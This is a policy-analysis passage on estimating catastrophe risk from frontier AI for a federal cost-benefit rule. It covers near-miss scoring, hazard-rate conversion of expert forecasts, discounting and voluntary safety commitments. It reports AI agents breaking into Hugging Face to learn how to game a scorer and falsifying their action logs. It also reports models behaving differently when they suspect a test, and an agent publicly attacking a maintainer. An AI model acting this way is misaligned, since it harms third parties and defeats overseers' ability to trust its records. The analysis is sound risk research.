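In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives that event a score of 4 in a million. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, and two of them made up about 65 percent of the total risk, so a regulator who only counted near misses would have given those two too little weight.

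Suppose an industry has 100 near misses and no accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. Ninety-eight of the near misses score 1 in 100,000 and two score 1 in 1,000. The scores sum to about 0.003 expected accidents, or 3 per million reactor-years. The rule of three, which uses only the absence of accidents, gives an upper limit of 3 per thousand reactor-years.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious publicly documented near miss involving AI agents took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must attack software through a specified flaw. During the test, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

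METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face and managed to run their own code on its servers. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and the agents were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognized that this went beyond their assignment and did it anyway. Some also experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this.

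The break-in fell far short of a catastrophe. To score it as the NRC would, the agency needs the probability that such an incident would have become a catastrophe, given everything that had already gone wrong. At least three more things would have had to be true: the agents were willing to do serious harm, they reached systems where they could do it, and people failed to stop them in time.

If each of these three conditional probabilities could be anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, their product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 2.7 percent. With one such incident a year and a cost of $500 billion per catastrophe, the expected loss is between $500,000 and $13.5 billion a year. The frontier rule's assumed cost of $60 million falls within that range.

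Nobody can yet narrow that range much. OpenAI and METR agreed to leave several questions out of the investigation, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR's team could not run the main model involved. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but it left some matters undisclosed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 28, the day before it agreed on the investigation's scope with OpenAI, METR had called for much deeper access in such cases, including running the models in similar situations and checking how often similar incidents occurred in training (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

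More access would help estimate the probability that the agents were willing to cause harm. It would help less with the other two probabilities, because there is no equivalent of the NRC's plant models for AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor may fail, but nobody can do this in advance for a general-purpose AI system because it operates in open-ended environments. A score for the July incident would also go out of date as soon as developers gave similar tasks to more capable agents.

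### Tests of unsafe conduct

Developers try to find dangerous behavior before it causes an incident by putting models in simulated situations where lying, cheating or sabotage would help the model reach a goal. They publish the results in safety and risk reports. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged it very low but not negligible. Such a report can show what a company tested and how it reached its conclusion. But an agency needs a numerical probability to calculate expected losses, which "very low" does not provide, and the company has an interest in the conclusion.

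The rule of three applies to these tests as well. If a model behaves well in 3,000 of them, the upper limit on its rate of misconduct is 1 in 1,000 per task. For a model that does a million similar tasks a day, that limit would allow up to 1,000 cases of misconduct daily. If the model detected signs of a test in 90 percent of the trials and behaved better as a result, only 300 trials are evidence of its ordinary conduct, and the limit rises to 1 in 100.

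That suspicion is the main weakness of this evidence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) cites experiments in which models changed their behavior when something in the prompt suggested a test. Tests can also make models look worse than they are if the scenario pushes them to role-play an evil AI. The Hugging Face agents are a further complication, because they knew that a scorer would evaluate them and responded by trying to deceive it.

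To avoid artificial tests, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, in conversations people had posted on X. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. In the most serious one, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, almost fivefold, while posts that looked relevant at first screening rose by only 70 percent. The researchers did not measure how many more people were using AI agents by March, so wider use could explain part of the increase.

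Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored each incident from 5 to 9. The counts fall steeply, from 516 incidents at 5 to 152 at 6, 29 at 7, 1 at 8 and none at 9. This series is a poor basis for estimating a catastrophe rate, because the scores combine the seriousness of the behavior with the quality of the evidence and were meant only for deciding what to investigate first.

### Two readings of the same record

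Skeptics can point out that billions of people have used these systems without a large disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that incidents had declined relative to use, although its data come partly from AI companies. On this view, the July break-in was an embarrassing security failure in which agents sought a better test score, and Hugging Face ended it by cutting off their access.

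Others are more worried by the trend. Early in 2026, a typical publicly known case of AI cheating involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. By July, hundreds of agents were working together for days and learning to falsify their records. One would also expect no catastrophes before AI systems became capable of causing one.

The skeptics have the better evidence about everyday harm, but a fall in everyday harm is weak evidence about rare disasters. The worried side is looking at the right kind of event, but it has very few cases, and serious ones may be easier to find now that AI agents get more attention. The record does not justify moving a baseline of 1 in 1,000 very far in either direction. An agency could decide before the next serious incident what kind of near miss would make it revise the number, because afterward each side is likely to see the incident as proof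 that it was right.

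## Turning long-range forecasts into yearly probabilities

Four years without a catastrophe hardly change an agency's estimate, so most of its baseline has to come from forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave probabilities of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but the analysis of the frontier rule covers 2028 to 2037. A 10 percent chance by 2100 could mean a baseline risk of anywhere from zero, if all the danger came in the 2060s, to 10 percent, if it all came in 2035. The agency also needs a figure for each year, because it discounts later losses more heavily.

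### Hazard rates

The annual hazard rate, *h*, is the rate at which an event occurs in a year, given that it has not happened before. If the rate is constant, the chance that the event happens at least once in *T* years is:

P(*T*) = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

An agency that starts with a forecast *P* can solve for the rate:

*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*

Multiplying a yearly probability by the number of years overstates the total, because it counts a decade twice if the event happens in two of its years. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four natural pandemics in the past 100 years, including COVID-19 and HIV/AIDS. At that rate of 4 percent a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is 33.5 percent, not the 40 percent that multiplying gives.

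If the rate changes over time, an analyst can add up the rates for each period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability is 1 − exp(−*H*). In an example from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a hazard of 0.01 every month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 percent. Gan also discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to limit each frontier company to a 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for ten years would have about a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

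Dividing a forecast by the number of years is simpler than taking a logarithm, and for small probabilities it is nearly as good.

| Forecast probability | Cumulative hazard | How far simple division falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 5% |
| 20% | 0.223 | 10% |
| 62% | 0.968 | 36% |

For a forecast of 10 percent or less, the error is trivial compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The panel's forecast for a smaller disaster is 62 percent, which is high enough that the agency needs to use the logarithm.

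### The panel's forecasts year by year

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, so the calculation here starts in the middle of that year. It reads "by 2030" as "by the end of 2030", and likewise for the later dates. The three forecasts then cover 4.5, 24.5 and 74.5 years. For the rate between two dates, the agency needs both forecasts:

*h* = [ln(1 − *P*₁) − ln(1 − *P*₂)] / (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

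Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the panel gives a 1 percent chance by 2030, and a 5 percent chance by 2050, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The rate from 2031 to 2050 is therefore (ln 0.99 − ln 0.95) / 20, or about 0.21 percent a year. The table applies the same method to the panel's other forecasts of such a catastrophe and to those of the 2022 tournament, which are counted from the end of October 2022.

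| Median forecast | Rate to end of 2030 | Rate 2031–2050 | Rate 2051–2100 | Total risk 2028–2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 2.1% |
| 2026 experts, no scenario | 0.067% | 0.086% | 0.062% | 0.8% |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.4% |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.3% |

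The last column combines three years at the first rate with seven at the second, assuming no catastrophe before 2028. For rapid progress, the cumulative hazard is 3 × 0.223 + 7 × 0.206, or about 2.11 percent.

An agency that fitted one constant rate to the forecasts for 2100 would get a probability of 1.4 percent for the decade under rapid progress and 0.27 percent under slow progress. Both figures are roughly 30 percent too low, because the experts expect lower annual risk after 2050 than before it. The meaning of "by 2030" matters less, since the totals would rise only to 2.2 and 0.41 percent if panelists took it to mean the start of that year.

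The timing of the risk between 2031 and 2050 is a bigger problem. Seven of the agency's ten years fall in that period, and the panel gave no forecast for any date inside it. With rapid progress, the decade's risk could be as low as 0.7 percent if all the risk from 2031 to 2050 came after 2037, or as high as 4.7 percent if it all came before 2038. The agency's guess of a constant rate is reasonable and falls between those extremes, but it did not come from the panel. The institute could remove much of this uncertainty by asking the panel to forecast the risk through 2037.

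Forecast risk can vary widely within a period, as it does in the AI models' forecasts that the institute publishes. In September 2026, their median was 0.01 percent for the next 12 months and 0.47 percent by 2030. If "by 2030" again means by the end of that year, the rate after the first 12 months is about 0.14 percent a year, 14 times the rate for the first 12 months.

An estimate with a single deadline gives only an average yearly probability. Shulman and Thornley convert their 17 percent risk of a global catastrophe per century into 1.85 percent per decade by assuming a constant rate. The AI Impacts median of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years comes to about 0.05 percent a year. The 2026 Delphi study's mean of 21.5 percent for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities within five years comes to 4.8 percent a year, but its threshold of harm is much lower.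 Answers to the AI Impacts questions without a deadline cannot be converted to a yearly rate.

### A published precedent

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) applied this method to the 2022 tournament's forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity. The domain experts' median forecasts were 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. Clancy converted these to 0.18 percent a year before 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05 percent after that. The superforecasters' yearly rates varied less, at 0.04, 0.06 and 0.05 percent for the same periods.

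Clancy calls these changes weak evidence. Most of them were much smaller than the statistical noise in the medians, and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity. Clancy also counted seven years from 2023 to the tournament's deadline at the end of 2030, when there were eight. With eight, the experts' first rate would be 0.15 percent. An agency should state its start and end dates exactly so that a reviewer can catch this kind of slip.

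### The smaller harm event

The panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A quarter of that chance (15.5 percentage points) falls by 2031, and half (31 points) falls by 2035.

| Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 3.1% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 5.1% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 4.0% |

For 2028 to 2037, the cumulative hazard is about 0.40, which gives a 33 percent chance of at least one event. Spreading 62 percent evenly over 24.5 years would have given 25 percent for the decade.

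These figures assume that the experts were estimating when the event would occur if it occurs by 2050. If they also allowed for dates after 2050, the half that falls by 2035 would be half of a larger probability. The chances could then be as high as 25 percent by 2031 and 50 percent by 2035.

Events of this size can also happen more than once, so the agency should multiply the damage per event by the expected number of events. If one event doesn't change the chance of the next, the expected number in the decade is the cumulative hazard of 0.40, about a fifth more than the 33 percent chance of at least one. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the expected number and the chance of at least one are so close that it makes no difference which the agency uses.

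### Medians that belong to different people

The expert who gives the median forecast for 2030 may not be the one who gives it for 2050. The medians in this invented panel of three match the real panel's forecasts for rapid progress.

| Expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate 2031–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 0.30% |
| B | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.05% |
| C | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.16% |
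| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.16% |

An agency that saw only the medians by date would calculate a rate of 0.21 percent for 2031 to 2050, about a third above the true median of the three experts' rates. With other answers, the calculated rate could be too low. The agency can avoid this error by converting each expert's answers into rates before summarizing them, but it needs the individual answers to do so.

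### When a falling rate does not mean falling danger

The panel's rates fall after 2050 in every scenario. This pattern can arise even if the danger never changes, so an agency cannot conclude from it alone that experts expect the world to become safer.

Suppose, for example, that a company buys some reliable hard drives and some poor ones, and each kind fails at its own constant rate. The poor drives fail first, so the failure rate of the remaining drives falls even though no drive has become more reliable. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) warns that a pooled fleet can therefore seem to have a period of high early failures that no individual drive has. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing the same effect in human mortality. Over time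 the average rate approaches that of the safest group, as *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes for two groups.

For AI, the groups are possible worlds. Suppose there is a 13 percent chance that advanced AI carries a constant 2 percent annual risk of catastrophe, and an 87 percent chance that it carries none. The probability of a catastrophe is then 1.1 percent by 2030, 5.0 percent by 2050 and 10.1 percent by 2100. These are almost exactly the panel's forecasts for rapid progress.

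In this example, the average rate falls from 0.26 percent in 2026 to 0.17 percent at the end of 2050 and 0.07 percent at the end of 2100. It falls because people who have seen no catastrophe by 2050 have more reason to think they live in the safe world, not because anything has become safer. The total for 2028 to 2037 is 2.3 percent, close to the 2.1 percent in the table, so the agency's baseline would hardly change. But the case for keeping the rule after 2037 would be very different, because in the dangerous world the rule would be needed as much in 2060 as in 2030.

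Mixtures of constant rates cannot explain everything in the table, because they never produce a rising rate, and the rate under slow progress more than doubles after 2030. The most likely reason for the increase is that the slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, and many experts probably expect more capable systems later.

### Dates that the agency cannot observe

Nobody will know until 2030 whether progress was rapid or slow by the panel's definition, so an agency cannot choose the matching row of the table for 2028 and 2029, even though the rapid and slow rates for those years differ by a factor of 12. It has to use a weighted average or the forecasts that don't assume a scenario. For 2031 to 2037, the risk is about 1.4 percent after rapid progress and 0.3 percent after slow progress. The agency could schedule a review of the rule for 2031, when it would know more about which figure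 is closer.

The panel's definition of catastrophe also makes the timing uncertain. It requires the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and a famine that began in 2029 might not pass that threshold until 2032. A rule has to work before the catastrophe starts. If the threshold always came two years after the start, the forecast for 2030 would cover only catastrophes that begin by the end of 2028. Shifting the panel's dates accordingly raises the total for 2028 to 2037 from 2.1 to 2.2 percent with rapid progress, and from 0.38 to 0.45 percent with slow progress. These changes are small for the decade as a whole, but the uncertain timing makes the estimate for any single year much less precise than its decimal places imply.

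### Is the danger temporary?

Some researchers expect a short period of high risk followed by a long one of low risk, for reasons that depend on where the danger comes from. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between "state hazard" and "step hazard". State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. If most of the danger comes from steps, it could end when the big steps are over. If most of it comes from models in use, it lasts as long as people use them, unless safety improves.

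Gan models an 18-month "takeoff" from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the probability of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a similar model in which three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. The hazard rate in those three months is about 0.35 a month, 15 times the average rate of the previous 15 months.

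These models assume that the peak is temporary, so they cannot be used to test whether it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts hazard only during the takeoff, and suggests this may be justified because a top-level AI still under human control could help align its successors. This is plausible, but it covers only the companies that succeed. A rival that finished two years later, or a criminal with a downloaded model, could bring the danger back.

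The more general argument for a temporary peak is that researchers learn. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that the risk from creating advanced AI will probably fall as researchers gain experience in making it safe. It suggests an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by about 1 percentage point per year, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. That rate is a rough judgment, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth raises the yearly risk at first, but society spends more on safety as it gets richer. In this model, faster growth can reduce the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

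In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, across a range of assumptions. If humanity faces a large risk every century, surviving this one is worth less, because a later catastrophe will probably destroy what was saved. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad thinks unlikely. At the panel's rates, the effect is modest for the people a federal analysis counts. If the risk is 0.2 percent a year, there is about a 90 percent chance that no such catastrophe happens in the 50 years after one is prevented.

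Forecasters disagree about whether the yearly risk rises or falls after 2100. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause, assuming that AI able to replace human labor cheaply exists by 2070. Hadshar reports that the experts' median was 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200, so their average yearly risk falls to about a seventh of its earlier level after 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, so their average yearly risk rises by more than half. The experts appear to expect the risk to peak this century, while the superforecasters appear to expect a danger that arrives later or lasts longer.

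Long-range forecasts may also decline partly because forecasters think something else may transform or end society first. Clancy makes this point about pandemic forecasts, and estimates from the tournament's answers that domain experts saw about a 30 percent chance of such a change by 2100, through extinction from other causes or explosive economic growth. Forecasters who give AI catastrophe a low rate after 2050 may likewise expect a world too different for the question to make much sense. Clancy's adjustment works out to less than half a percent a year, so it matters very little for 2028 to 2037.

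For the frontier rule, it matters whether a peak in risk would fall inside the ten years. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than a decade away, though they add that people may also be better prepared by then. An agency that doesn't know the date will still end up with a fairly flat baseline. Suppose a peak carries a 5 percent risk, lasts 18 months and is equally likely to begin at any time from 2031 to 2050. Averaged over the possible dates, the risk is about 0.25 percent a year, although the actual risk would be concentrated in 18 months. A rule with a long phase-in period could miss the peak entirely, and a flat baseline would not show this.

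### Timing and discounting

Each year's expected loss is that year's probability times the damage. The discounted expected loss is the sum of these yearly losses, each divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years from the start of 2028. The table shows how much an expected loss of $1 billion is worth at the start of 2028, depending on when in the decade the risk falls. Losses are assumed to occur at the end of each year.

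| When the risk falls | At 7 percent | At 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2028–2030 | $875 million | $943 million |
| Evenly over 2028–2037 | $702 million | $853 million |
| Evenly over 2035–2037 | $545 million | $767 million |

At a 7 percent discount rate, the expected loss is 61 percent larger if the risk peaks early than if it peaks late. At 3 percent, it is 23 percent larger. The panel's yearly rates are close to even. At 7 percent, the same $1 billion would be worth $707 million with rapid progress and $663 million with slow progress, because more of the risk comes late when progress is slow. An agency that uses the panel's medians therefore loses little accuracy by spreading the decade's risk evenly. It should still test an early and a late peak, since the panel's answers don't rule out either.

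### Harm after 2037

A common mistake with long-range forecasts is to apply a rule's effect to the whole cumulative probability. Suppose the frontier rule removes a fifth of the risk in each year from 2028 to 2037 and then ends. With rapid progress, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 falls from 10 percent to about 9.6 percent. Cutting the full 10 percent by a fifth would give 8 percent, overstating the benefit about fivefold. The forum post *Summary* describes Thorstad's criticism of arguments about human extinction that similarly confuse cumulative risk with per-century risk.

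If the rule stays in force after 2037, a ten-year analysis leaves out some of its benefits. At a 7 percent discount rate, a benefit of $100 million a year is worth $702 million over ten years, and continuing it forever would add $726 million. At 3 percent, the ten-year value is $853 million, and the later years would add almost $2.5 billion. But companies would also go on paying to comply. If a rule's yearly costs and benefits are steady, a longer analysis raises both in the same proportion and does not change which is larger.

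The cutoff matters more when a rule's costs come before its benefits. In Gan's model, safety research done now lowers the hazard of every later AI model. A rule that made developers do more of this research before 2037 would have all its costs within the ten-year period but many of its benefits after it. The agency could report those later benefits on a separate line and state its assumption about how quickly the knowledge goes out of date.

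A rule that only delays development can lead to the opposite error. If it moved a dangerous step from 2036 to 2038, a ten-year analysis would count the risk as prevented, although people would face it two years later. Apart from anything learned in the meantime, the only gain is that the loss is discounted for two more years, which lowers its expected present value by about 13 percent at a 7 percent discount rate and 6 percent at a 3 percent rate. Under Gan's distinction, the delay also adds risk, because people would spend two more years exposed to the state hazard of existing models. To avoid counting a delayed catastrophe as prevented, the agency should compare the risk with and without the rule up to the same level of AI capability, as well as up to the same date.

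## Counting developers' voluntary safety practices

Frontier developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and try to block harmful requests, although few laws require it. An agency has to estimate how much of this would continue from 2028 to 2037 if it never adopted the frontier rule. Practices that would continue belong in the no-rule baseline, where they lower both the rule's benefits and its costs.

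The baseline also includes practices that companies would later adopt on their own. The Mercatus Center's *Baselines* gives the example of an industrial accident that leads other companies to improve their own plants. If developers isolate their test agents better because of the Hugging Face break-in, the analysis cannot count that improvement as a benefit of the frontier rule.

In the extreme case, a rule changes nothing. In 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that its rule on greenhouse gases from new coal plants would have no costs or benefits, because it expected nobody to build such a plant. The Mercatus Center praised the analysis but asked why the agency should issue the rule at all. The EPA answered that the rule would be worthwhile if circumstances changed. A regulator of frontier AI could make the same argument, but it would have to estimate how likely developers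 are to abandon their safeguards.

### The EPA's test

EPA's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2010) include a test for such cases, which EPA calls "over-compliance", as when factories pollute less than existing rules allow. If the factories would keep doing so without the new rule, their cleaner practices belong in the baseline. But if they cut pollution only because they expected a stricter rule, and may relax without it, the costs and benefits of those practices should be attributed to the new rule. When it is unclear which applies, EPA suggests showing how the results change under different assumptions.

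The current edition, EPA (2024), keeps the same logic but allows analysts to assume over-compliance only in limited circumstances. EPA explains that companies take voluntary actions to improve public relations, avoid regulation, reduce legal risks or gain the benefits of a government program. Analysts may include voluntary reductions in the baseline if they expect them to occur without the rule, but EPA warns that such actions are often hard to measure. Neither edition binds other agencies, though any agency could adopt the reasoning.

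Applying the test to AI is harder because the frontier rule is only one of several regulatory threats. Suppose a developer screens biology questions because it fears regulation from Congress, California or the European Union. It might well continue screening if the frontier rule were dropped, because those threats would remain. The agency should therefore ask what would happen without this particular rule but with the other threats still in place.

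A company that hires a safety team a month after the agency proposes the rule may be preparing to comply. When companies change their behavior in anticipation of a rule, EPA lets analysts start the comparison on the date of the proposal or earlier. The agency could record developers' practices before it announces its plans, so it can later separate early compliance from what companies were already doing.

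### The carmakers' braking pledge

In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that the pledge would achieve this three years sooner than a regulation, according to EV Design & Manufacturing's *Automakers, regulators agree to add auto braking to cars by 2022*. Consumer Watchdog (2016), an advocacy group that had petitioned for a regulation, complained that NHTSA had negotiated the pledge behind closed doors to avert a regulation.

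NHTSA was still relying on the pledge in January 2017. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), it predicted that the pledge and its own safety ratings would put automatic emergency braking in nearly all light vehicles, but it left open the possibility of a rule. Congress ordered one in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024.

By then, the carmakers had largely kept their promise. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* reports that about 90 percent of light vehicles made in 2022 had automatic braking. For its cost estimate, the agency used a baseline in which every new light vehicle had the technology but no standard governed how well it worked. The estimate of $354 million a year therefore covered only improvements to the systems, with new software for every vehicle and extra hardware for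 about 5 percent of them.

The rule still had large benefits, because the pledge covered only low speeds. The vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes at more than 25 miles per hour. The rule also requires systems to brake for pedestrians, even in the dark. NHTSA estimated that these requirements would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles, with net benefits of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion. The standard was still in federal regulations in August 2026 (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*).

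Nearly every company can keep a safety promise that leaves most of the danger in place. If the frontier agency finds that all developers test their models, it still has to check whether the tests cover the abilities most likely to cause a catastrophe.

The precedent also shows that companies can keep a safety practice after their original reason for adopting it is gone. Even if Consumer Watchdog was right that the carmakers wanted to avoid a rule, by 2024 they had built the technology into their designs and had little reason to remove it. NHTSA was less confident about pedestrian detection, partly because it protects people outside the vehicle. Safeguards against an AI-assisted epidemic have the same weakness, since most of the people they protect are not the developer's customers.

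### What happens when an agency ignores existing protection

An agency that leaves existing protections out of its analysis may lose in court. In the D.C. Circuit's *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), insurers challenged a rule that would have brought annuities whose returns depend on a stock index under federal securities law. State insurance laws already regulated these annuities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that federal disclosure requirements would help investors make better decisions and would increase competition among sellers.

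Chief Judge Sentelle accepted the SEC's interpretation of the statute but not its economic analysis. The SEC had not determined how much information and protection investors already had under state law, so it could not know whether the rule would improve them. The SEC replied that the law had not required it to do the analysis. The court held that the SEC had to defend the analysis because it had relied on it when issuing the rule. The court vacated the rule in July 2010 while the SEC was still studying each state's law, and the SEC then withdrew it.

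The court decided the case under a statute that requires the SEC to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the case concerned existing law, not voluntary practices. A frontier AI regulator would have different duties, but a court could apply the same reasoning to a claim that its rule makes AI safer, because the agency cannot support that claim without estimating how safe developers already make AI.

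The court also rejected the argument that the rule would help competition by making the law clearer. Almost any rule would do that, even one that left the annuities to the states. An agency that defends the frontier rule as a single national standard would face the same objection.

### What developers have promised

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which names abilities that would make a model dangerous and describes how the company will test for them and respond. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

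Developers have also made promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would have internal and external testers examine new models before release and would protect their weights from theft. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. That supports including the practices in the baseline, although a stated intention is weak evidence of what companies will do in 2037. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

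Developers sometimes go further and hold a model back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019. In 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release, but by June 12 it had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An agency should usually treat withholding as a delay that can give defenders time to prepare, rather than as permanent protection.

The newest promise is the White House Accord of September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which describes a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to protections against unintended access to systems and that President Trump plans a ten-person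 board to oversee AI safety.

The administration's AI task force met with the companies in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. An audit can show whether a company follows its own controls, but it lowers the risk only if someone acts on the findings. The agency will have little basis for estimating the Accord's effect until the auditors have done some work.

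The Accord also shows why the EPA's test is hard to apply. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. Some companies may have signed to prevent that, and others because they wanted the audits anyway. If the government made it binding before the agency finished its analysis, the audits would be included in the baseline as a legal requirement, whatever the companies' motives.

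### Legal duties

Existing law belongs in the baseline even if developers dislike it. The table compares legal duties with voluntary promises.

| Source | What it asks of developers | If a developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards | The company can rewrite its own policy |
| 2023 and 2024 commitments | Test security; set risk thresholds | Public criticism |
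| 2026 Accord | Internal controls, board reviews and outside audits | Public criticism, perhaps binding rules |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar duties | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on the model's sale |

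SB 53 makes part of a voluntary framework legally binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does more to prevent secret changes than to keep safeguards strong.

The EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks. It applies to models that companies offer in Europe, but a developer that sells the same model worldwide may use many of the same safeguards everywhere. The European Commission's power to restrict models took effect in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly the Commission will use it.

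Analysts normally assume that companies obey existing law. EPA recommends testing a lower compliance rate when there is evidence of violations. For a rule on renovating buildings with lead paint, for instance, the agency assumed 75 percent compliance because of the construction industry's record with earlier safety rules. The AI laws are too new for developers to have a comparable record.

The state laws might not survive until 2037. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed the legislation he called for.

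The EPA faced similar uncertainty in 2019 when it repealed a 2015 rule that defined which waters federal law protects. Nobody knew how many states would keep protecting waters to the 2015 standard, so the agency used several baselines. The agency regulating frontier AI could likewise calculate its results with and without state AI laws. If its rule would override those laws, it should also subtract the protection people would lose.

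### Have developers kept their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers scored what companies had disclosed publicly. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a company may score zero for a measure it has in place. But an agency cannot give a company credit for measures that nobody outside can confirm. The agency could ask developers for confidential evidence, or use the Accord's audits if the companies agree to share them.

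The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* in July 2025. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe. The institute's standards are stricter than what the companies had promised, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

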